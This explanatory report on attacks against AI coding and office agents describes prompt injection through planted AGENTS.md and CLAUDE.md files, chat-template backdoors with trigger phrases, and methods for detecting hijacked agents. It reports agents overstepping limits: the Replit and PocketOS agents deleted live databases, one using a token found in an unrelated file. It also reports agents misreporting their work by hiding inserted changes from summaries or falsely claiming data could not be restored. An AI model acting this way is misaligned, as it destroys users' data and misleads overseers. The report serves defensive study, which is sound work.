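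In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a malicious npm package, function-color. The researchers traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file written for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the Downloads folder. They could not determine how the file got there but assume that a browser saved it from a compromised website, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*.

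That explanation is plausible, because a website can save a file to Downloads without a click. The operating system asks for approval before it runs a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't need approval. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) adds that Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in folders it trusts, which include Downloads once the user has worked there. By Forever Security's own count, about half of its customers run a coding agent in that folder, though they may not be typical of other developers.

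The file was 13 kilobytes long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. The researchers say this helped the attack, because a short request to install the package gets refused.

Forever Security then reproduced the attack. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that a test web page saved the file to Downloads as the visitor left the page. When the researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings and then installed the package. The attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. Most tests used a harmless stand-in that only opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine.

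The changed settings are the most serious part of this result because they apply to the whole computer. Codex had added a server called "project tools" to its configuration and then loaded it in every later session, whatever folder the user opened. The instruction had led the agent to install a poisoned connector, and deleting the AGENTS.md file would not remove it. The connector remains until somebody checks the agent's settings.

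The researchers also tested Claude Code with a CLAUDE.md file they wrote. They found Claude much harder to fool, and the attack that worked was quite different. In the file, they instructed Claude to save a small settings change, which they described as the address of the company's internal gateway. After the change, Claude Code sent its requests to a server the researchers controlled instead of to Anthropic.

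Claude Code followed the instruction about half the time, although it normally asks a person to approve such a change. Each request carried the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account without running any code on the user's machine.

This change also persisted, but only in one folder. The next time Claude Code started there, the attacker could use their server to pose as the model and tell the agent to run commands without the sandbox that restricts what they can read or change. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers got code to run in the first session by having Claude Code start a helper agent, which connected through their server immediately. Mynavi News gives 50% as the rate at which Claude Code ran remote code, but Help Net Security's fuller account gives that figure for the settings change.

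The two success rates don't show that Codex is nearly twice as easy to attack. The researchers used different files with different aims, and Help Net Security doesn't report how many attempts they made with either agent. Both rates apply only when the file is already in place and the user starts the agent in that folder.

Forever Security argues that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows the file in its folder is working as intended. But the developers can change the intended behavior. For example, Codex already distinguishes between trusted and untrusted folders, so OpenAI could make it never trust Downloads.

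An installed package can also write the instruction file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security team built a malicious library for the Go programming language. When the library detected that it was running inside Codex, it created an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and leave the change out of the summary. A developer who read only the summary would not have known about the delay.

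OpenAI replied that the attack does not significantly increase the risk that a malicious library already poses. This is partly right, because a library that can write files can do harm without an agent. But the agent puts the attacker's change into the developer's own code, where it can remain after the developer removes the library.

### The Amazon Q Developer extension

Some prompts are part of a program's code. The program's developers can edit them, and so can anyone else who gets a change into the code before a release. Users who install that release have the altered prompt until they install a corrected version.

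In July 2025, an outsider got a change into the public code of the VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. VS Code is a popular code editor, and Amazon released the altered extension as version 1.84.0. The added code was supposed to start Amazon's command-line agent on the user's machine with a prompt containing instructions to delete files and cloud resources.

Amazon said in its security bulletin that the attacker had exploited a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions in Amazon's build system. It confirmed that the malicious code had reached users as part of the extension, but said a syntax error had stopped the code from running, so it made no changes to any services or customers' environments. Amazon revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

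If Amazon is right, the attacker's mistake protected its customers from damage, since the company's checks had already let the code through. The case shows that an attacker can use an over-permissioned token to get a harmful prompt into a large company's official release. The prompt never reached a model, so the case doesn't show whether the agent would have carried out the instructions.

### Chat templates

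A chat template is the small program that puts a conversation's messages in order and adds the markers that separate them. It runs every time the model receives a request, and most users never look at it.

People who run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, usually get the chat template with it. In GGUF, a popular format, one file holds both the template and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. The original developer typically releases a full-size version, and other people make smaller GGUF copies that need less memory, so a company may trust a model because of its well-known developer but get the template from a stranger.

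Anyone who repackages a model can edit its template. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who downloads a popular model, changes the template and republishes the file. The attacker doesn't need to retrain the model or access the victim's systems. The change lasts as long as the victim uses the file, and anyone who shares the file passes the change on.

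### A backdoor with a trigger phrase

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. In this attack, the condition is a trigger phrase in the user's latest message. Let m be the conversation, T(m) the text that the normal template produces from it, and h the attacker's hidden instruction. The altered template T′ then works as follows:

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} h + T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains the trigger phrase} \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

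The plus sign means the template puts h in front of the normal text, ahead of the operator's own system prompt, so the model receives h as a system instruction.

Without the trigger phrase, the model receives the same text as it would from the clean template. Ordinary test questions therefore can't reveal the backdoor unless one of them contains the phrase. The attacker can choose a phrase that the intended victims often type, so they activate the backdoor themselves. The addition takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

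Fogel and colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They asked 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: the clean or altered template, with or without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers.

With the clean template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. With the altered template and the trigger, this fell to 14.8%, and one model, Llama-3.1-70B, got 0.2% right. With only the altered template or only the trigger, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Some of that change must be random variation, because the altered template produces the same text as the clean one when there is no trigger.

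The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model correctly answered "a priest" without the trigger, but answered "a doctor" when the trigger was present. A user who didn't know the answer would have had no reason to doubt the second reply.

Another hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in answers. On average, the models did this 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in text that a web page doesn't display, and 67% when it was encoded. They never did it without the trigger. The researchers also ran three of the models in four programs for running open-weight models. The success rates differed by less than 5% on average, as one would expect, since each program runs the template supplied with the file.

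### What happened when agents used the altered templates?

An altered template can make an agent take harmful actions as well as give wrong answers. In one demonstration, Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent a shopping task in a mock online shop. The template's backdoor was set to activate when the latest message in the conversation contained text typical of a payment form, which happened when the agent reached the checkout. The agent first sent the customer's name, addresses and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase and reported success. This happened in all four trials that reached the checkout and in none of the three that didn't.

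In the other demonstration, the researchers used the CodeScout-14B model with OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. The hidden instruction was to insert a link to the attacker's script in any web application the agent built. When the trigger appeared, the agent did the legitimate work and added the link without mentioning it. The script then ran in the browser of anyone who opened the application, so an attack like this can reach people who have never used the agent or downloaded the model.

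The researchers ran a broader test on two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. They report 3,868 runs, with 2,268 on AgentDojo and 1,600 on Agent Security Bench. These totals match 567 and 400 tasks run under four conditions each, so they appear to cover only one model. All three models would bring the total to about 11,600. Only a quarter of the runs combined the altered template with the trigger, and the others served as controls.

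On AgentDojo, which includes banking, travel and office tasks, the triggered attack succeeded in 68.9% of cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. In Agent Security Bench, where the attacker tries to make an agent choose a malicious tool, the attack succeeded in 83.0% of cases with Mistral-8B and 33.5% with GPT-OSS-20B. However, GPT-OSS-20B chose the malicious tool in 17.2% of cases even without an attack, so the backdoor only about doubled its rate.

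Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's low rate on AgentDojo to its reasoning before acting, not to any safety property. In most of the failed attacks, the model either ran out of space for its reasoning or focused only on the user's task. Running out of space is hardly a defence, but a model that ignores a hidden instruction and does what the user asked has resisted the attack, whatever the reason.

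The researchers also tried defences against prompt injection. One marks text from outside sources so that the model can recognise it as data. The hidden instruction isn't in that text, so marking it could not have helped much, and it made no measurable difference. A stronger defence, which gives the agent extra instructions about what to ignore, reduced the attack's success with Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%. But the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks, even without an attack. The claim that the backdoor bypasses every tested defence is therefore slightly too strong, although a company could not have used the defence that reduced the attack's success.

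The agent tests on these two benchmarks used small models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. Fogel and colleagues expect more capable models to be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully, but acknowledge that they found only a correlation. The best models of 2026 resist most poisoned tool descriptions, but that resistance might not carry over to an instruction that appears to come from the operator.

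The researchers temporarily uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, whose automated scans raised no warning. The scans check for threats such as malware and unsafe code. An altered template contains neither, because it only adds text under a certain condition. Comparing the template with the original developer's copy would reveal the extra lines. Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models, had not committed to a fix by the time of publication.

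### BadTemplate

In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also hide an instruction in the chat template, but leave the model to check for the trigger. Their template adds the same text to every system prompt. The text names a trigger word or sentence and the answer to give if it appears. Otherwise, the model is supposed to behave normally.

The researchers tested the attack on six open and three closed models, using five datasets for sorting sentences into categories. The highest success rate was 100%, which is little indication of the typical rate. Putting a sentence in the wrong category is also much simpler than operating a web browser. A single trigger word worked better than a whole sentence, though the researchers consider a sentence harder to notice.

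BadTemplate adds its malicious text to every request, so a company that records the full text its model receives could find it in any of them. The design by Fogel and colleagues adds the text only to requests that contain the trigger, so a sample of ordinary requests would look clean. BadTemplate also depends on the model to apply the condition correctly, whereas the other design's template checks for the trigger with a simple text search.

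The tests on closed models show that these models can follow such an instruction once it is in the system prompt, but an attacker can't put it there with a template bundled with a file on Hugging Face. Developers that serve a model from their own computers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, also control its chat template, so the bundled template never reaches the model. The attacker would need another way to insert the instruction, such as write access to a customer's stored prompts.

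A company that runs a downloaded model can inspect the model's template, but a company that rents an open-weight model from a host usually can't and must trust that the host checked which file it loaded.

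## Is a compromised agent as fast as a compromised human account?

Once an attacker can steer an agent or has stolen its token, the damage depends partly on speed. Security companies often warn that agents act at machine speed, which suggests that a hijacked agent is more dangerous than a stolen employee login. The comparison depends on how many actions each takes per hour, how many hours a day it works, how much it can access and how long it takes someone to shut it out.

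### A simple model of the damage

The following model is an illustration with made-up numbers. Let R be the number of records within reach, r the number the attacker takes per hour, and T the hours until someone cuts off the access. The damage D, counted in records, is

$$D = \min(R,\ r \times T)$$

The loss grows with time until the attacker has taken everything within reach, and then it stops growing.

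Suppose the coffee-machine company's office agent and a clerk's login can both reach the same 50,000 emails, tickets and invoices, and the company takes four hours to stop an attack. An attacker who logs in as the clerk and copies 200 records an hour by hand gets 800. A compromised agent that copies 200 a minute, or 12,000 an hour, gets 48,000. To limit the agent to 800 records, the company would have to stop it within four minutes.

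If the agent and the clerk can each reach only 500 records, the attacker gets all 500 either way. The agent needs two and a half minutes and the person two and a half hours, but the company reacts too late in both cases. Speed also stops mattering if nobody reacts for a little over ten days, because a person copying 200 records an hour without a break would have all 50,000 in 250 hours.

Speed therefore matters most when the account can reach many records and the company reacts slowly to the agent but quickly to the person. If the company blocks the clerk's account after an hour, it loses 200 records, but if nobody checks the agent until the next morning, it loses all 50,000, which is 250 times as many. If the company had stopped the agent after an hour too, the agent would have taken 60 times as many records as the clerk's account.

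### How quickly do intruders use human accounts?

Several security companies published measurements in 2026 from intrusions they had investigated, mostly in 2025. CrowdStrike (2026) reports breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first system to another. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives the time to exfiltration, when the intruder copies data out of the company. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) also covers exfiltration, along with attempts to reach Active Directory, the Microsoft system many companies use to manage accounts. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives Mandiant's figure for dwell time, which is how long an intrusion lasts before it is detected.

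| Measured from the start of the intrusion | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a second system, average for criminal groups | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Exfiltration, fastest quarter of cases | 1.2 hours | Palo Alto Networks |
| Attempt to reach Active Directory, median | 3.4 hours | Sophos |
| Exfiltration, all types of attack | 78.83 hours | Sophos |
| Detection, median | 3 days | Sophos |
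| Detection, median | 14 days | Kutscher |

The two exfiltration times differ so much partly because Palo Alto Networks' 1.2 hours (72 minutes) covers only the fastest quarter of cases. The announcement of its findings, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), attributes that figure to "the fastest cases", which makes it sound like a record. Another reason is that Palo Alto Networks worked with large organisations, while 84% of Sophos's cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Mandiant's median dwell time includes espionage cases, whose own median was 122 days.

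Individual intrusions can be much faster. The quickest breakout CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds, and in another case exfiltration began within four minutes of entry (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*). Mandiant's widely quoted 22 seconds is instead the median time before one criminal group hands its access to another, when the intruders have not necessarily stolen anything. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the investigations.

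These figures only approximately describe human accounts. Sophos traced 67% of its cases to a compromised identity, such as a stolen password, but in Mandiant's cases attackers most often got in through a software flaw. All four companies sell security products or services, and they mostly see incidents serious enough for a client to ask for help.

None of the figures shows how many records an intruder copied per hour, so they are more useful for estimating T than r. Sophos found that exfiltration came 1.87 hours before detection. If the company cut off access 1.87 hours after copying began, the person in the example would get 374 records and the agent 22,440. If copying began at once and lasted for Mandiant's 14 days, both would get all 50,000.

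### Working hours and reach

An agent can keep working after employees go home for the night. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, makes a related argument in *AI agent attack vector* (2026), that people log in for each session whereas an agent logs in once and runs continuously. This is true of an employee doing ordinary work, but an attacker with a stolen account can use it outside the employee's working hours.

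In Sophos's cases, 78.85% of exfiltration took place outside the victim's working hours, which Sophos counts as 8am to 6pm on weekdays. About 70% of the week falls outside those hours, so the thefts were only slightly more common then than if they had been spread evenly across the week. The pattern was much clearer for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, with 88.10% of deployments out of hours. Attackers evidently use human accounts around the clock. Working hours would limit only a lone attacker who copies records by hand. At eight hours a day, that person would take 22,400 records in 14 days instead of all 50,000.

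Many agents start only when someone gives them a task, so they don't always work at night, and a poisoned connector may steal data only as fast as its users work. The postmark-mcp connector copied emails only when its users' agents sent them. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the attacker receives a summary of thirty invoices when an analyst asks about a supplier. If the analyst asked again soon afterwards, the attacker would mostly get the same thirty.

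Compromised agents and compromised human accounts don't clearly differ in how much they can reach. Palo Alto Networks analysed more than 680,000 identities in cloud accounts and found that 99% of the users, roles and services had excessive permissions. An agent with delegated access can usually reach no more than the employee it acts for, but one with company-wide access may reach far more.

Someone who steals an ordinary login often has to break into further systems before finding anything valuable, and breakout time measures how long the first step takes. The office agent is already connected to mail, customer records and tickets, so whoever misdirects it can skip that step for those three systems. This may be a bigger advantage than the agent's speed, although the published times don't allow a direct comparison.

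### The Replit deletion

The best-known examples of fast damage by agents are accidents. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025, a Replit coding agent being tested by Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

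The only evidence of how quickly the damage happened is the agent's own statement that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". This is plausible, since one command can delete a database, but the agent's statements were unreliable. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, yet LatestLY reproduces his post of 18 July reporting that the restore had worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. That change limits what the agent can reach during development but does not slow it down.

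### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) gives the founder's account. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), written by an employee of Railway, which hosted the database, gives the provider's side.

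The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. This required a Railway access token, which the agent found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete live data. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the volume immediately. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too.

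Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a single workspace or project, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make this option obvious. A token restricted to the staging environment would probably have prevented the deletion. Crane's complaint still has some merit, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act but not what it can do there.

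According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. Abdelwahab confirms that a single request deleted the database immediately, but gives no duration. The nine-second figure is weak evidence of how fast an agent thinks, because a person who pasted the same command into a terminal would have deleted the database just as quickly. The agent itself looked for a token and decided to use it, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says how long that took.

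Someone who deleted the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent did its damage quickly because it used the API that Railway had built for automated programs, where a request took effect at once.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is fast compared with the responses in the intrusion reports but was far too late to prevent the deletion. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and on the Saturday people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports, and now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs as well.

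The model above doesn't cover restoring deleted data. A delay before permanent deletion gives people time to restore the data, even if they respond slowly and the agent acts fast. Theft has no similar remedy, because a company can't recall emails that a stranger has already copied.

Neither accident involved an attacker. They show that an agent with enough access can destroy a database before anyone can react, and an attacker who had hijacked the same agent could presumably have done the same. They don't show how long the hijacking would have taken, or how fast an agent can steal data.

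### A stolen account can run a script

The example of 800 records against 48,000 is unfair in one important way, because an attacker who logs in as a clerk doesn't have to copy records by hand. A short program can request them through the clerk's session. A 27-second breakout probably also requires some automation. In one ransomware case, Palo Alto Networks recovered scripts the attackers had used to spread through the network and disable security controls across hundreds of systems.

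A script may even be faster than an agent, because it doesn't have to wait for a model to process the conversation before each action. If each step takes five seconds, an agent makes 12 calls a minute and must retrieve about 17 records per call to reach 200 a minute. The thief in the Salesloft Drift breach used queries that could return up to 10,000 support cases at a time. Five queries of that size would cover all 50,000 records in the example. A coding agent can avoid these pauses by writing and running a script, but that script runs at the same speed as anyone else's.

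An agent is more likely to save time between the copying steps, when an intruder has to work out where the valuable data is and how to handle errors. Palo Alto Networks simulated an AI-assisted attack that reached exfiltration in 25 minutes, about a third of the cutoff for the fastest quarter of real cases. But this was a vendor's simulation, and the AI was the attacker's own tool rather than a victim's hijacked agent.

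An attacker can also use a human account and an agent together. An intruder with an employee's login may be able to ask the company's AI assistant for network maps and administrators' manuals. Palo Alto Networks investigated an insider who similarly used their own company's assistant to research internal systems, write an attack script and fix its errors. In such cases, comparing the speed of the account and the agent makes little sense.

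The security companies disagree about how much AI contributed to the faster attacks of 2025. Palo Alto Networks considers it a major cause. Sophos confirmed only one attacker's use of generative AI in its whole caseload, a fake video, but acknowledges that such use is usually very hard to prove. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Stronger models have since appeared, so this evidence doesn't show how fast attackers work now.

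### What slows an agent down?

Some services limit how many requests an account can make in a given time. If the mail provider allowed the office agent ten records a minute, the four-hour loss would fall from 48,000 to 2,400. The same limit would slow a script that used the clerk's login, if the service applied it to both. The limit has to count records rather than requests, because one request can return thousands of records. Crane criticised Railway for having no rate limit on destructive operations, but a rate limit wouldn't have saved his database, since the agent needed only one request.

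Approval steps can slow an agent to the speed of the person who approves its commands. Prisma, a database software company, added such a step to one of its tools in version 6.15. According to Prisma, the tool refuses an agent's most destructive commands until a person explicitly consents, but only if it detects that an agent is sending them. Prisma considers this step insufficient. Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that these accidents are failures of the tools more than of the agents. He has a commercial reason to say so, since the post promotes Prisma's new version, but the PocketOS case supports him because a delay in Railway's system would have made the agent's mistake easy to reverse.

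A model may also stop an attack by refusing, and the best models of 2026 resist most published attacks made through tool descriptions. This protection is unreliable when the agent makes the mistake itself. According to Crane, PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules, but the agent deleted the database anyway.

Agents eventually finish their task, lose track of it or run out of room for the conversation, but this does little to limit theft. Fortune reported in July 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had worked on a coding project by itself for nearly seven hours. In that time, an agent copying 200 records a minute could take about 84,000, more than the 50,000 in the example.

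### Which version of the claim holds up?

Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02* makes the strongest claim about speed, that "human intervention is impossible once tools start executing". Adversa, which sells security for AI systems, offers no measured times. The claim fits PocketOS, where one request did all the damage, but not a theft that takes hundreds of steps, because anyone who notices it partway through can still stop the rest. Okta claims more moderately that an agent's potential damage grows with the time until someone detects it. This is correct until the agent has taken everything it can reach.

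A compromised agent can do damage much faster than a person working by hand, and probably about as fast as a script running on a human account with the same access. These reports do not show that it is faster than the script. CrowdStrike (2026) found that attackers had injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations, but it gives no times for the attacks. A fair test would give a hijacked agent and a scripted login the same access to the same system and time both.

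It may not matter much to the coffee-machine company which of the two would be faster. If the company takes eight hours to react, an agent taking 12,000 records an hour will get all 50,000. Reacting in four hours would save only 2,000 records, while halving the number the agent can access would save 25,000.

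## Why might nobody notice, and what would reveal it?

A hijacked agent may send out customers' records without setting off an alert, even at a company with good conventional security, and the company can't respond until somebody notices the attack.

### The agent has permission for every step

Most security software looks for events that should not happen, such as a failed login or an unknown program running. A misdirected agent may cause none of these, because it presents a valid token, calls approved tools and reads data it is allowed to read. When the office agent looks up a payment history, the database records the same query whether a clerk or a malicious email prompted it.

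The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026), an article apparently written by a security vendor, argues that a monitor can't judge an agent's action without also knowing the agent's owner, its permissions and normal behaviour, how sensitive the data is, where it is going and who started the request.

The article gives an example that involves no attacker. An employee asked an AI assistant to start a mass email, but the send failed because of a limit on recipients. The assistant offered to send the messages from the employee's personal mailbox instead, and the employee agreed without realising that this bypassed the company's approved system.

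### Trend Micro's database agent

In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park, a threat researcher at Trend Micro's TrendAI Research group, describes a similar case involving an attacker. In his 2026 scenario, a company has isolated its database, restricted its network connections and passed an audit. It then connects an AI agent to sort support tickets. One Saturday morning, someone shares a screenshot of a public comment thread containing every authentication token from the live database. The agent had posted them from its own account, using its approved tools, and no alert went off.

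The attack begins with a ticket that contains an instruction in ordinary prose, so a filter that searches incoming traffic for attack code finds nothing. The ticket sits harmlessly in the database until the agent reads it, retrieves the tokens and posts them as a comment. The audit log records these steps as routine operations.

The story is an illustration with no named victim. Park calls it "not hypothetical", but his evidence is a vulnerable connector, mcp/postgres, which was advertised as giving read-only access to a database. A flaw, public for more than a year, let callers get around that restriction. People had downloaded the connector more than 100,000 times from Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software. Trend Micro reported the flaw in January 2026, and the package disappeared from the site soon afterwards. Datadog Security Labs separately reported that Anthropic's reference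 connector for the same type of database, now archived, let callers run arbitrary database commands.

There is better evidence that the attack method works. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* reports working attacks on a read-only database, a support-ticket agent and a system that reads customers' passports. Park reports that the passport attack, tested on 13 leading models, worked fully or partly against models from nearly every vendor. These results show that an attacker can steer such agents, but not how often this happens or how often a real company would miss it. Park also doesn't say in the first article what monitoring was running when no alert went off.

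Controls that most teams already own might have stopped the token theft, although TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* says they don't stop this attack. Park argues that database permissions control which tables an agent can read but not which rows. But an agent that sorts tickets presumably doesn't need the token table, so ordinary table permissions could have blocked the theft. A filter that searches outgoing comments for strings that look like tokens might also have caught it.

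### The logs name the employee

The agent in Park's story had its own account, but many agents don't, according to data Nudge Security collected from its customers' systems and published in November 2026. Employees now build agents inside project trackers, sales databases and automation tools, and these agents often work through their creator's OAuth grant or API key. "Your logs show the employee, not the agent," the company told Help Net Security.

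If a sales manager builds an agent that later exports the whole customer list, the log will attribute the export to the manager. An investigator can't easily tell which of them did it, and the manager may not know either. A monitor that models the manager's usual activity will also mix the manager's behavior with the agent's, which makes a change in either harder to spot.

Nudge found at least one Anthropic integration in 74% of the organisations and an OpenAI integration in 67%. Among organisations with any agents, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms, so a security team may have to check several sets of logs. Nudge says that agents often use their creators' credentials, but does not say what share do.

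When announcing an earlier edition, Nudge Security (2026) said that it observes AI use directly instead of surveying staff, who may not know or admit what they use. But the data covers only Nudge's customers, who may use more AI than other companies or supervise it more closely. Nudge also sells software for finding and governing AI tools, so it benefits from alarming figures.

### The data bypasses the company network

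Many companies inspect the traffic that leaves their network. But when an employee gives an AI tool access to company files, the tool's servers can fetch them directly from another cloud service. The files then never cross the company's network, so inspecting its traffic won't reveal the transfer. In Nudge's data, Google Workspace was the most common service connected to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

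Some companies route their agents' traffic through a gateway, a server that checks each request. This works for agents they host themselves, but an agent built into Salesforce can read customer records and write comments without going through the gateway. Attackers can also target the gateway itself. The Hacker News reports that attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, in March 2026. The malicious packages were available for about forty minutes, and the security company CloudSEK estimated that more than 2,500 organisations were exposed, though not necessarily compromised.

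The only evidence may then be in the cloud services' own logs, and for some connectors there may be none. MCP has no audit trail by default, as Shen and colleagues point out, so unless someone adds logging, a company may have no record of which tools its agent called or who connected to which server.

### The answer looks right, and nobody owns the agent

Users report software that stops working, but a hijacked agent can do what the user asked while also doing what the attacker wants. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the analyst gets a believable answer about the supplier and has no reason to report a problem.

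A suspicious log entry is useful only if somebody reads it, and dormant agents may have no owner to read their logs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 5% of respondents to the SANS Institute's survey did not know whether their organisation ran AI agents.

Proofpoint (2026), which sells security products, surveyed more than 1,400 security professionals. Of these, 52% were not fully confident their controls would detect a compromised AI system, and only a third felt fully prepared to investigate an AI-related incident. The 52% may include people who were fairly confident, and confidence is a poor measure of whether the controls work.

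### What would reveal each weakness?

Each weakness can leave signs, but most of them are visible only by comparison with an earlier record.

| Weakness | Signal | Record that must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned connector | Changed tool description | A copy of the description the company approved |
| Poisoned connector | Data going to a new destination | Tool calls with their full inputs, and the connector's network connections |
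| Stolen token | Unusual volume, location or client | The provider's log of requests, covering several normal weeks |
| Manipulated template | Unexplained edit | A version history that shows who changed what |
| Manipulated template | Shift in behaviour | Earlier answers to a fixed set of test requests, and the full text sent to the model |

Checking for changed tool descriptions is easy but reveals only some poisoned connectors. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 82 malicious variants of real MCP servers. In 52 of these, they changed only the server's behaviour, so the list of tools and descriptions stayed the same.

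Destinations matter because a theft can otherwise look identical to ordinary work. An agent that recalls a project deadline and emails it to the team performs the same operations as one that recalls a secret and emails it to an attacker. *Retrieval Observability Bounds* found that a detector which looked only at the operations flagged both, since the two differed only in the recipient's address. (*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) is the study's full title.)

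*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Detectors that saw only details such as tool names and response lengths scored about 0.64, while those that read the inputs and responses scored above 0.89. A log that records only "email sent, 14:02" is therefore of limited use. But full logs may contain customers' data and passwords, so the company has to protect them too.

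Some thefts don't appear in the tool calls. The postmark-mcp connector added an extra recipient after the model called it, so only the mail logs would have shown the address. King and colleagues recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or contact another machine. For attacks in which a connector secretly copied data into a log, detectors averaged 0.586 on the agent's own records and 0.976 on system calls. A company can collect system calls only on machines it controls, so this method can't help with a connector that runs on its publisher's machines.

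When an attacker uses a stolen token, the service that accepts it usually has the best evidence. In the Drift breach, requests came from addresses Drift did not normally use, and some queries could return thousands of support cases. If an attacker misdirects the agent instead of stealing its token, the address and client stay the same, so the company has to rely on the volume or destination of the data to detect the attack.

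A company that keeps every version of its prompts can easily find an edit, so CodeWall's claim that such an edit leaves no trace depends on the company's record-keeping. Repeating a fixed set of questions can reveal a general change in behaviour, but a backdoor with a trigger phrase is more likely to show up in a record of the full text sent to the model after the template has run.

### How well do detectors work?

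Several 2026 studies tested automatic detectors on records of agents' actions. A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of normal sessions it flags.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. The monitor shows a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then asks whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. One suspicious action is enough to flag the session. The tests used recorded sessions from the AgentDojo tasks, with two models making the judgement.

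*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) also uses a language model to label actions as benign, suspicious or malicious. The audit flags a session after one malicious label or three suspicious ones. Another version calls the model only when simple rules detect something unusual. After tuning, this version used about 70% less text than the full audit and gave fewer false alarms, but missed more unsafe sessions.

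*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) sets traps for the agent. It adds fake tools that no legitimate task requires, plants fake credentials and checks recipients against an approved list. An agent that calls a fake tool or sends money to an unlisted account sets off an alarm.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner that reads tool descriptions | 15.9% | 16.3% | King and colleagues |
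| Three detectors trained on session records | 91.7% to 98.1% | 2.6% to 4.0% | King and colleagues |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | Abbasi and colleagues |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | Abbasi and colleagues |
| Full audit by a language model | 81.5% | 11.8% | *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* |
| Cheaper audit, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* |
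| Traps and approved lists | 90.7% and 100% | 0 of 485 runs | Rassul and Rashid |

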